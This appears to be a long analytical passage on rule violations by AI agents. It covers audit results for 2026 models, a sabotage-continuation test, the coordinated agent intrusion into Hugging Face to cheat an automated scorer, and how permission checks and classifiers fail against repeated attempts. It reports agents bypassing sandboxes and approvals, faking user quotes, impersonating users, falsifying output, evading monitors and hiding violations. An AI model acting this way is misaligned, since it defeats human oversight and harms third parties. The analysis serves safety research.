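An agent asked to label an issue that doesn't exist in a project's tracker may improvise by creating the issue and then labeling it. If no one has told it not to, this is a bad guess about what the user wants rather than a violation. The versions of the test that include instructions against improvising come closer to measuring violations. In those, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview responded to the instructions better than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

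### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

The table continues the series through September 2026. Much of its data comes from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which one language model puts the tested model into more than 1,000 scenarios and another scores its behaviour.

| Model (2026) | Capability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic's most capable model so far | Fewer reckless acts than earlier models |
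| Opus 4.8 (May) | Below Mythos Preview | Far fewer reckless and destructive acts than Opus 4.6 and 4.7; overall about level with Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Above Mythos Preview | Overall about level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 (July) | No higher overall than Mythos 5 | Overall better than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's most capable model so far | Overall better than Mythos 5, slightly behind Opus 5 |

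Greater capability does not seem to make models more careful by itself. Anthropic found Mythos 5 no better behaved overall than Opus 4.8, a less capable model from the same period, and Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than its less capable contemporary, Opus 5. Behaviour improved from each Opus model to the next and from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which suggests that changes in training matter more than capability. The differences are mostly small, though, and Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

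The audit's overall scores combine how often a model behaves badly with how severe that behavior is, and they also count cases where the model helps a person do harm, so they are not violation rates. Mythos 5.1 gave such help more readily than Opus 5 did.

Narrower measures are more informative about violations. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than any previously released Claude model. It tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5, but it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval. It successfully cheated in its training environments at one of the lowest rates of any recent model.

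For Opus 5 itself, Anthropic reported "no new concerning alignment properties", which is reassuring but gives no rate.

### Rates in everyday use

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models, which avoids the artificial scenarios. It counts completions (single model responses), and an agent may need many of them for one task.

The company reports that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 each tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions. Because these figures are only upper limits, we can't tell from them whether the rate is rising or falling. The rate per task could also be much higher than the rate per completion. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent and attempts were independent, an agent that needed 100 completions per task would make at least one attempt in about 1 percent of its tasks.

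Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, except for limits on network access, which it got around about as often. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered whether a network block was meant for it, then tried to bypass the block anyway. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 probably got around restrictions less often than Mythos 5.

Fable 5.1 may have been slightly more likely to misstate what its user wanted when instructing other agents. In one session, another agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new agent, claimed to be the user and said it had written the review itself. In another session, it passed an approval check by making up a quotation from the user. Anthropic says any increase may come from changes to its safeguards and the agents' instructions rather than from the model.

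The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview. It attributes the increase mainly to wider use, because the final model was reckless less often than its predecessors.

### More capable models that did worse

Andon Labs, an outside company that tests AI agents, found an early version of Mythos Preview more ruthless than older models. The company had AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation, told them to maximise profits and warned them that all but the most profitable would be shut down. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment it had not been billed for.

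Neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 did anything like this, although Andon Labs had already found those two more aggressive than earlier Claude models. But hard bargaining does not necessarily break a rule, and the instructions encouraged it. A weaker agent might also lack the business skill to make a competitor dependent on it. Anthropic could not give Andon Labs the final version to test, so this result may not apply to that version.

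Other outside testers gave each model a record in which an AI research assistant had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and measured how often the model actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% |

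Anthropic reports that the last two figures come from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the table and did worst, which counts against the view that capability makes agents more careful. But more training reduced its rate from 12 to 7 percent, and the later Opus models hardly ever continued.

When Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way, its output did not match its written reasoning in 65 percent of cases, according to Anthropic, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. No model in these tests started sabotage on its own, so the tests measure what a model does after a violation has begun, not how often it begins one.

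Tests of OpenAI's models show a more direct sign of an increase. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

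These rates count completed attacks, so they depend on both willingness and skill. For example, the two models might have been equally willing, each trying in 30 percent of runs, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding nearly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol about one time in five. The increase would be just as bad for anyone whose systems were attacked, whatever its cause.

Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report did not say how often the model exceeded that scope. If companies hold back their worst-behaved models in this way, a comparison of released models will make progress look smoother than it was.

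### What training added and took away

Anthropic has also described two cases in which particular training seems to have increased bad behaviour. In one, the company found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login credentials during training. Anthropic says that related cheating then appeared in exercises outside the training set. This is what one would expect from the substitution argument, and it happened during a leading developer's ordinary training.

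Anthropic removed the faulty exercises only from later training runs, but their effect on the finished model seems to have been limited, since Mythos 5.1 still had one of the lowest rates of successful cheating. Other parts of the training may have counteracted the exercises, or the habit may have stayed mostly within similar tasks.

In the other case, Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 to run a business and deal with hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. The company left this training out for Opus 4.8. In Andon Labs' simulated business, Opus 4.8 showed no clear cases of the earlier misconduct, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

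This isn't a controlled experiment, since much else presumably changed between the two models, but it shows how violations and useful skills can come from the same training. A developer that wants only the skills needs a different way to teach them, and Anthropic says it is working on one.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Newer models may behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. When the AI Security Institute asked models to tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks, Opus 4.8 was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.7.

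Some evidence counts against this explanation. When Anthropic weakened the patterns in Opus 4.8's activations that represent being tested, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. The model also had more trouble spotting tests built from real coding sessions. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's private suspicions with a method it did not apply to older models, so the result can't show whether suspicion has grown.

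Test suites also change. Anthropic's audit grew from about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview to about 1,300 for Opus 4.8, and the company changed one of the models that conduct it. The safest comparisons are therefore between scores from the same round of testing.

Some scenarios begin from real sessions in which an earlier model had behaved badly, so a new model that was equally reckless, but in different situations, would look less reckless than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this bias but doesn't believe it had much effect.

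Safeguards can make the tested system differ from the one people use. The AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's filters, so its figures apply to the model and not the public product. The public version of Fable 5.1 passes some sensitive requests to older Claude models, and in Anthropic's audit this arrangement behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone. Researchers should test the model by itself when studying capability and the product when studying harm to the public.

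Developers also train against the behaviour they measure, so a fall in measured violations may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic says its tests generally don't reuse training scenarios, which reduces this problem. But it has less control over behaviour it doesn't measure well. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's own tests, caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. The company also says its audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together, which are the settings where people are likely to use more capable agents.

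Capable models may be better at avoiding detection too. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing more often than any other model. Recorded violations are only part of the total:

*recorded violations = actual violations × share detected*

If an older and a newer agent commit the same number of violations, but monitors detect 80 percent of the older agent's and 40 percent of the newer one's, the newer agent will have half as many recorded violations.

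The chance of seeing a rare incident depends on how much people use a model. Anthropic says that the worst acts it saw from Opus 4.8 were milder than those of Mythos Preview, but that staff had also used Opus 4.8 less before its release. If a severe incident happens once in 100,000 runs, staff have about an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one in 200,000 runs, but only about an 18 percent chance in 20,000 runs.

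Models' suspicion that they are being tested, targeted training and undetected violations all tend to make newer models look better than they are. Greater skill and wider use tend to raise the number of violations even if willingness is unchanged. Allowing for these effects, the evidence suggests that willingness to break rules probably fell across much of Anthropic's 2026 series, mainly because of training. It doesn't show that violations per run have fallen wherever breaking the rule takes skill, and results from the two OpenAI models suggest that this rate can rise sharply.

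### Separating skill from willingness

Researchers could separate skill from willingness by running every scenario in two versions. In one, the instructions forbid a certain way of finishing the task. In the other, they allow it. The permitted version shows how often the agent is able to use that method, which gives an estimate of willingness:

*violations per usable opportunity ≈ violations per run when forbidden ÷ successes per run when allowed*

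Suppose an older agent succeeds with a method in 20 percent of runs when the method is allowed and uses it in 6 percent when it is forbidden. A newer agent succeeds in 90 percent and uses it in 27 percent. The newer agent commits four and a half times as many violations, but both agents take about 30 percent of their usable opportunities. If the newer agent used the forbidden method in 9 percent of runs instead of 27, it would still commit more violations per run than the older agent, but its willingness to break the rule would be only a third as high.

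The estimate assumes that an agent tries the method whenever it is allowed. An agent that prefers another permitted route would look less able than it is, so the allowed version should make the method the only practical way to finish. Researchers should also count failed attempts, which show that an agent is willing to use the method even when it lacks the skill.

All the models should face the same scenarios, with the same tools and safeguards. Where possible, the scenarios should come from real sessions, so that they are harder to recognise as tests. Researchers would need to check a sample of the runs in which a model did something forbidden, to see which were slips or mistakes. They would also need to include weaker and stronger models with the same training in carefulness.

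Small differences between models would take many runs to detect, roughly 8,000 per model for an 80 percent chance of telling a violation rate of 0.3 percent from one of 0.6 percent. An outside organisation would also have to keep the test scenarios secret from developers between model generations, because developers could otherwise train the next model specifically for them.

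## Whether violations do more harm than slips and happen together

Even a good estimate of how often agents break rules doesn't measure how much damage each violation does, which is the severity term in the harm formula. Timing also matters, because a thousand failures on one day can be harder to repair than a thousand spread over a year. People who worry more about violations than slips therefore need to show that violations do more harm on average or are more likely to happen together.

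### Why a purposeful act might do more harm

Chance largely determines what a slip damages. A mistyped path often points to a folder that doesn't exist, and the agent gets an error message. An agent that breaks a rule to reach a goal chooses its target, and if it is blocked, it can use the error message to plan another attempt. It also applies all its skill to the attempt, so an agent that programs better is better at getting around a block. If it hides what it did, people may take longer to limit the damage.

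The difference matters most for systems that rely on several checks. Suppose three checks each miss 1 in 100 random errors, and that whether one check misses an error has no bearing on whether the others do. Then:

*share of errors that pass all three = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = one in a million*

An agent that is trying to get past the checks can try again after it fails. If it learns which check stopped it, and can keep what worked against one check while it works on the next, it needs about 100 attempts per check on average. That is about 300 attempts in all, instead of the million it would need if it had to start over each time. The agent may also exploit something the checks have in common. For example, if all three read the same log, an agent that can alter the log may defeat them together.

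The figure of one in a million can be wrong for slips too. If one error in 1,000 is of a kind that no check covers, at least one error in 1,000 will get through. But a slip gets through such a gap only by chance, while a purposeful agent may search for it.

The purpose behind a violation can also limit its damage. An agent that breaks a rule to pass a test usually gains nothing by deleting the surrounding files, whereas an agent that slips might delete them by accident.

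### Why failures might happen together

Suppose *N* agents each fail with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between the failures of any two. If *r* is 0, one agent's failure makes another's no more likely. If *r* is 1, they all fail together or not at all. Then:

*variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]*

Each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance by itself, and *r* times that amount for each of the *N* − 1 other agents. The table gives the results for 1,000 agents that each fail 1 percent of the time.

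| Correlation | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, so it changes expected harm only if the damage from one failure depends on how many others happen. It can, because people can repair only so many failures at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each do one task a day with a 1% chance of failure, and staff can undo up to 20 failures a day before they cause lasting damage. With no correlation, an average of about 0.003 failures a day would exceed that limit. With perfect correlation, the average would be 9.8, because all 1,000 agents would fail on one day in 100 and staff could undo only 20 of those failures. However, a thousand identical failures are easier to notice than ten scattered ones, and a single correction may fix them all.

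Agents' failures can be correlated even if the agents don't communicate. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may respond to the same obstacle with the same shortcut. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 copies, none breaks a rule on nine days in ten, when they can do their work honestly. On the tenth day a tool stops working, and each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of breaking a rule to get around the fault. The group averages 10 violations a day, but they come about 100 at a time, and the correlation between any two copies' violations on a given day is about 0.09. Slips would follow the same pattern if the fault confused the agents instead of blocking them.

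### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another.

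The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since there were 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests.

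On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the programs. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

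On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day, agents used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to read its files and then run their own commands. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts show that some agents committed knowing violations, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not have considered the work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. They examined only 10 to 30 transcripts on this point, too few to establish how many of the 700 agents committed knowing violations.

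The accounts differ on the agents' main goal. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several goals per agent. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 were trying to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

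### How the agents influenced one another

Before they exchanged any messages, the agents already had a common reason to break rules. No model had solved 22 percent of the tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

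Some agents found the same tricks separately. At least three seem to have falsified the recorded output of their own commands before another agent published the method that spread, although the investigators had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built new ones by 8 July. OpenAI says that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, which probably made the research model more likely to come up with it.

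These common causes don't explain how quickly the attack spread. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose to more than 90 percent within hours. Without the board, most of the agents would probably never have learned of the opportunity.

Some agents also seem to have followed the others' example. One recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Others agreed, sometimes under pressure, to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group information. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all.

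No agent tried to alert a person, and an automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none did would have been about six in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1 percent, or their silence was strongly correlated. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. An organisation that runs many copies of a model can't assume that one of them will report the rest.

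### The harm and its causes

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines. They also copied some private test data and put parts of it in public repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

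This was a serious intrusion, but the agents don't appear to have destroyed much. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent obtained a credential that would have let it delete or restart the company's machines, and decided on ethical grounds not to do so, although it kept using other stolen access. Agents had also caused an earlier outage at OpenAI, on 4 July, apparently by accident, when they sent so much traffic to the package store that it stopped working.

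The incident supports the arguments from persistence and skill. Getting into Hugging Face took a long series of steps, many of which failed at first, and could hardly have happened through random error. The incident gives much less support to the argument from concealment. Agents falsified some recorded output in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but every case the investigators found was a small test. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues may have missed subtler cases, because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

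OpenAI also missed a chance to intervene, and concealment had little to do with it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

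The agents were also wrong about the scorer. It never read their transcripts, so the flags they had already calculated would have earned full marks. They broke into Hugging Face largely to solve a problem that didn't exist. Reason's term "mistaken circumvention", which he used for the operators at Chernobyl, fits this well. The agents got the false belief from their reading of the test's published description and passed it to one another on the board. Hundreds of agents can therefore share an honest mistake as well as a violation, and here the violation depended on the mistake.

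OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and an unexpected way to communicate. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". Both descriptions could be accurate. The conditions were unusual, but some of them will recur because broken tasks and shared software are common.

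### The case against the asymmetry

A single slip or mistake can do severe and irreversible damage, as when agents deleted Guillemot's home directory and the live files behind the Windows junctions. Neither agent was persistent or trying to hide anything. Their access determined how much they could destroy. Slips can also stay hidden without deception, as with the silent failures Wu documented in a personal assistant.

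Most violations may be minor. For example, the cheating that METR found in its own capability tests would mainly spoil a test result. METR also judges that even the agents in its catalogue of incidents were far from able to keep an unauthorised copy of themselves running if people were determined to shut it down. METR says routine monitoring could have caught those incidents, but monitoring limits harm only if someone acts on the alert, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so in June.

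There is also good evidence that honest errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models agreed more often than chance would predict, and substantially more so if they were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same architecture. If that trend continues, more capable agents may make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may happen together.

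*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. We can work out what this means for someone who averages three forecasts, assuming that the errors are equally large and average out to zero:

*variance of the average ÷ variance of one forecast = (1 + 2 × correlation) ÷ 3*

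Averaging three forecasts would reduce the variance by 67 percent if they were independent and by 53 percent if their correlation were 0.2. At a correlation of 0.77 the reduction would be only 15 percent, so consulting three models that correlated would add little to consulting one.

The comparison with people is rough, because everyone tends to be wrong about surprising events and the human figures come from other research. The 0.77 figure also can't be used as *r* in the formula for the number of failures, because it measures the size and direction of forecasting errors, not whether agents fail at a task.

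Both studies tested answers rather than actions, so they mostly measured mistakes, such as false beliefs, and not slips. Copies of a model might slip at different moments even if they share false beliefs. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more from run to run in longer attempts, which gives this some support, though their measure doesn't separate slips from other failures. Violations and mistakes may well both be strongly correlated while slips are less so.

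### What incident data would decide

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents pursuing a goal can get past obstacles that would stop a random error, and that hundreds of them can join the same violation within hours. Nobody has shown that the average violation does more harm than the average slip, or that violations are more strongly correlated than slips and mistakes, although there are arguments for both parts of the asymmetry.

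To compare the severity of violations and slips, researchers would need a register of all agent failures, including trivial ones, with the damage recorded separately from the cause. They can't estimate average harm from published cases, because companies and journalists choose the most striking ones. The register would also have to be large, because a few severe cases can dominate the average for either type of failure. Suppose 999 violations in 1,000 do one unit of harm each and the other one does 10,000. The average is about 11 units, but a random sample of 100 would miss the severe case about nine times in ten and give an average of 1.

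Measuring correlation would take many groups of agents, because a single incident can't show how much the number of failures varies. Researchers could give the same tasks to many groups of 100 copies of an agent and count slips, mistakes and violations separately. If the groups averaged one violation each, the variance in violations per group would be about 1 if the copies behaved independently, and about 11 if the correlation between copies were 0.1. Letting copies communicate in only half the groups would separate the effect of their influence on each other from the effect of shared training and obstacles.

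Incident reports should also record which checks each failure got past. If two checks each miss 1 in 100 errors independently, about 10 errors in 100,000 should get past both. If 500 do, the checks share a weakness. If this excess appeared only for violations, it would be good evidence that agents acting on purpose get past checks in a way that agents making slips don't.

It would also help to know how much worse the agents would have behaved if destruction had served their goal. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to examine whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, but the Hugging Face investigation did not cover this. Researchers could rerun the attack in a simulation where the only way to reach the scorer is to delete someone's files. But the outside investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated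 it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

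## Which safeguards work on slips and which on violations

Many of the usual safeguards for agents come from ordinary software engineering, where developers designed them to prevent accidents. They help an agent do what it meant to do, so they may achieve little when the agent meant to break a rule.

### What slip prevention assumes

An enforced format stops an agent from producing a malformed tool call. This helps when the agent has chosen an acceptable action but might express it incorrectly. A forbidden command with correct syntax still gets through.

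A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. A dry run of the cleanup step would probably have shown Guillemot's agent that it was about to delete his home directory. But a dry run only helps if someone objects to the list, and an agent that intends the deletion will see what it expected and go ahead. The agent also has to be honest about whether it did a dry run. An early version of Mythos Preview once falsely described a real attempt to post a comment as a dry run.

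Confirmation prompts require the agent or its user to approve a risky action, on the assumption that whoever answers will notice the danger and want to avoid it. Reminders repeat a rule shortly before it matters. They help an agent that has forgotten the rule, but give no new information to one that has considered the rule and decided to break it.

Automatic retries make sense when a call failed because of a passing fault, such as a time-out. But if a safeguard refused the call, a retry gives the agent another chance to get past it. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model retry some failed actions hundreds of times, despite growing evidence that they couldn't succeed.

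All these measures are meant for an agent that wants to follow the rule and needs help doing so. If the agent decides to break the rule, they can make the violation more reliable. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, may not edit the tests, and can't find a legitimate fix. If it decides to edit the tests anyway, the enforced format makes its command valid, the dry run confirms that the edit will work, and a retry repeats the command if the connection drops.

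### Why Reason wanted different remedies

Reason argues that errors come from problems in handling information and violations from problems of motivation. If so, better information and design should reduce errors, while reducing violations means changing what people gain or lose by following the rules. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* makes a similar distinction, linking violations more closely to attitudes and social influences, and errors to limits in mental abilities.

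Remedies for errors mostly change the conditions in which people work. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes British studies in which a few signals accounted for a very large share of the cases where trains passed a stop signal. This suggests that the cause was hard-to-see or badly placed signals rather than especially careless drivers. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, considers training the key to avoiding mistakes, but says it can't eliminate slips, because people make them on familiar tasks that need little concentration. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) also says that telling people to take more care isn't enough to control risks.

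In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason treats a violation as a choice based on expected benefits and drawbacks. Saving time is an immediate benefit, while an accident seems remote. He thinks organisations should focus on making compliance more rewarding rather than on stiffer penalties, and that procedures should describe the quickest workable way to do the job, which many don't. Reason attributes nearly 70 percent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures, and some petrochemical workers said the job wouldn't get done if they followed theirs to the letter.

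Safety rules can also create violations. After an accident, organisations often ban an action that contributed to it. Each ban narrows the range of permitted actions, but the range the work requires may stay the same. Eventually some jobs can't be done without breaking a rule, and people do them anyway. A developer who blocks another action after every agent incident could cause the same problem.

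The North Sea survey that identified four predictors of violations also tested a simpler theory, that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. Supervision and punishment explained only 20 percent of the variation in violations, compared with 64 percent for the four predictors and 67 percent for all of them together. Supervision may still be useful. If everyone in the survey worked under similar supervision, it could explain little of the difference between them, however much it restrained them all.

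*Bending the rules II*, by Hudson, Lawton and colleagues, still recommends supervision, along with better procedures and structured discussions in which workers agree on what to change. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, also recommends explaining why rules exist, improving the safety culture and removing reasons to cut corners, such as unrealistic workloads.

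For an agent, a workable procedure provides a permitted way to finish the task or, if there is none, a way to stop and report the obstacle. An agent's incentives and norms come largely from training, so developers can avoid rewarding shortcuts and train the model not to repeat the violations they catch. Supervision consists of monitoring and permission checks, which can cover every action the agent takes.

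### Telling agents not to

The easiest safeguard to apply against a violation is an instruction that forbids it. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks on a graphical desktop, the model improvised less if its instructions discouraged improvising. For a set of coding tests, Anthropic wrote a longer instruction that told the model to stop and ask if anything was unclear, to get approval before destructive operations, and to report failures honestly instead of working around them. With this instruction, Mythos Preview almost always avoided irreversible operations.

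Instructions were less reliable during training. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the model in about 0.2 percent of training episodes for extending its access when something blocked it. The company says prompts asking models to avoid this were "not always effective", but doesn't say how much they helped. Training rewards successful results, which can work against an instruction. The instruction in the coding tests, meanwhile, gave the model something acceptable to do when it got stuck. Either difference could explain why instructions worked better in the tests, but Anthropic didn't test them separately.

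The wording of an instruction may matter, because different wordings address different failures. *OverAct* (2026) uses five alternatives to a neutral prompt:

- a list of the only tools the agent may use;
- an order to do only what the user explicitly asked;
- an order to access as little data as possible;
- a requirement to state what the user is asking for before acting;
- an order to ask one question before acting, and not to guess, if it is unclear which tools the request calls for.

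Stating the request and asking a question should mainly prevent mistakes about what the user wants. The other three safeguards set limits, but none gives the agent a way to proceed if it can't finish the task within those limits.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that increasing a model's reasoning effort did not reliably keep it within its authority, so more reasoning is not a dependable substitute for clear limits. Anthropic had found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was less destructive when it reasoned in writing first. The two results are compatible because reasoning may help an agent notice a danger without making it respect the limits of its permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* suggests that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority.

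Instructions can also fail through a lapse. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that Summer Yue had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but take no action until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction. This makes a lapse a more likely explanation for the first deletions, though it doesn't explain why the agent continued after she later told it to stop.

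### Permission prompts and automatic checks

Coding agents often ask the user to approve each command, which protects against both slips and violations if the user reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests.

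Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, an AI system that reads the session and decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic compared the classifier with human review in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), according to the software vendor Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

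The study is strong evidence against relying on people to approve every command. It is weaker evidence about violations, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands, whereas an agent trying to get a forbidden command approved might choose one that looks safer or try again after a refusal.

Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary requests. The technology site BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives the sample sizes as 52 overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary requests. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

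*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports much worse results from an independent test. Its tasks made the user's aim clear but left other details unclear, such as exactly what the agent should act on. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 128 scenarios, including cleaning up old code branches, restarting services and cancelling jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions.

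| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Action judged too risky | 27 | 115 |
| Action judged acceptable | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions and blocked 20 percent of the acceptable ones. Even among the 160 actions that reached its last tier, it missed 70 percent of the risky ones. Another Claude model labelled which actions were too risky, with some human verification, so the figures depend partly on how that model interpreted what the user had authorised.

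These results are compatible with the 89 percent from Anthropic's later study because the tasks were so different. A classifier can recognise a dangerous command more easily than it can decide whether "clean up the old branches" covers a particular branch, because both it and the agent may lack the information to tell. Permission checks are therefore likely to be weakest against mistakes about the scope of a request, whether or not the agent means well. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives the same warning about unclear requests and missing context.

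Repeated attempts make a check less effective against violations than against slips. If it misses a share *m* of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, then:

*chance that at least one of k attempts gets through = 1 − (1 − m)^k*

With a miss rate of 17 percent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 61 percent, if the misses are independent. An agent that made a slip will usually correct it after a refusal, while an agent pursuing the forbidden result may keep trying. Auto mode limits such retries by eventually referring repeated refusals to the user. Anthropic said in April that auto mode appeared to reduce the risk of reckless acts substantially, but that it did not expect auto mode to eliminate that risk.

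Huang raises a different problem, that users approve operations one at a time while the harm comes from the whole sequence. A user could approve 47 reasonable steps without seeing their combined effect. One answer is to ask users to approve the plan and its intended result. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They seem to read plans more carefully, although they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

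### A permitted way to finish or stop

Many of Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were situational violations, in which missing access or a fault blocked the work. Some began because the sandbox was too restrictive for the job. Providing the access or repairing the fault removes the cause. Ezell and colleagues list both unavailable tools and excessive access as possible causes of incidents, so an agent should have what its task needs and no more.

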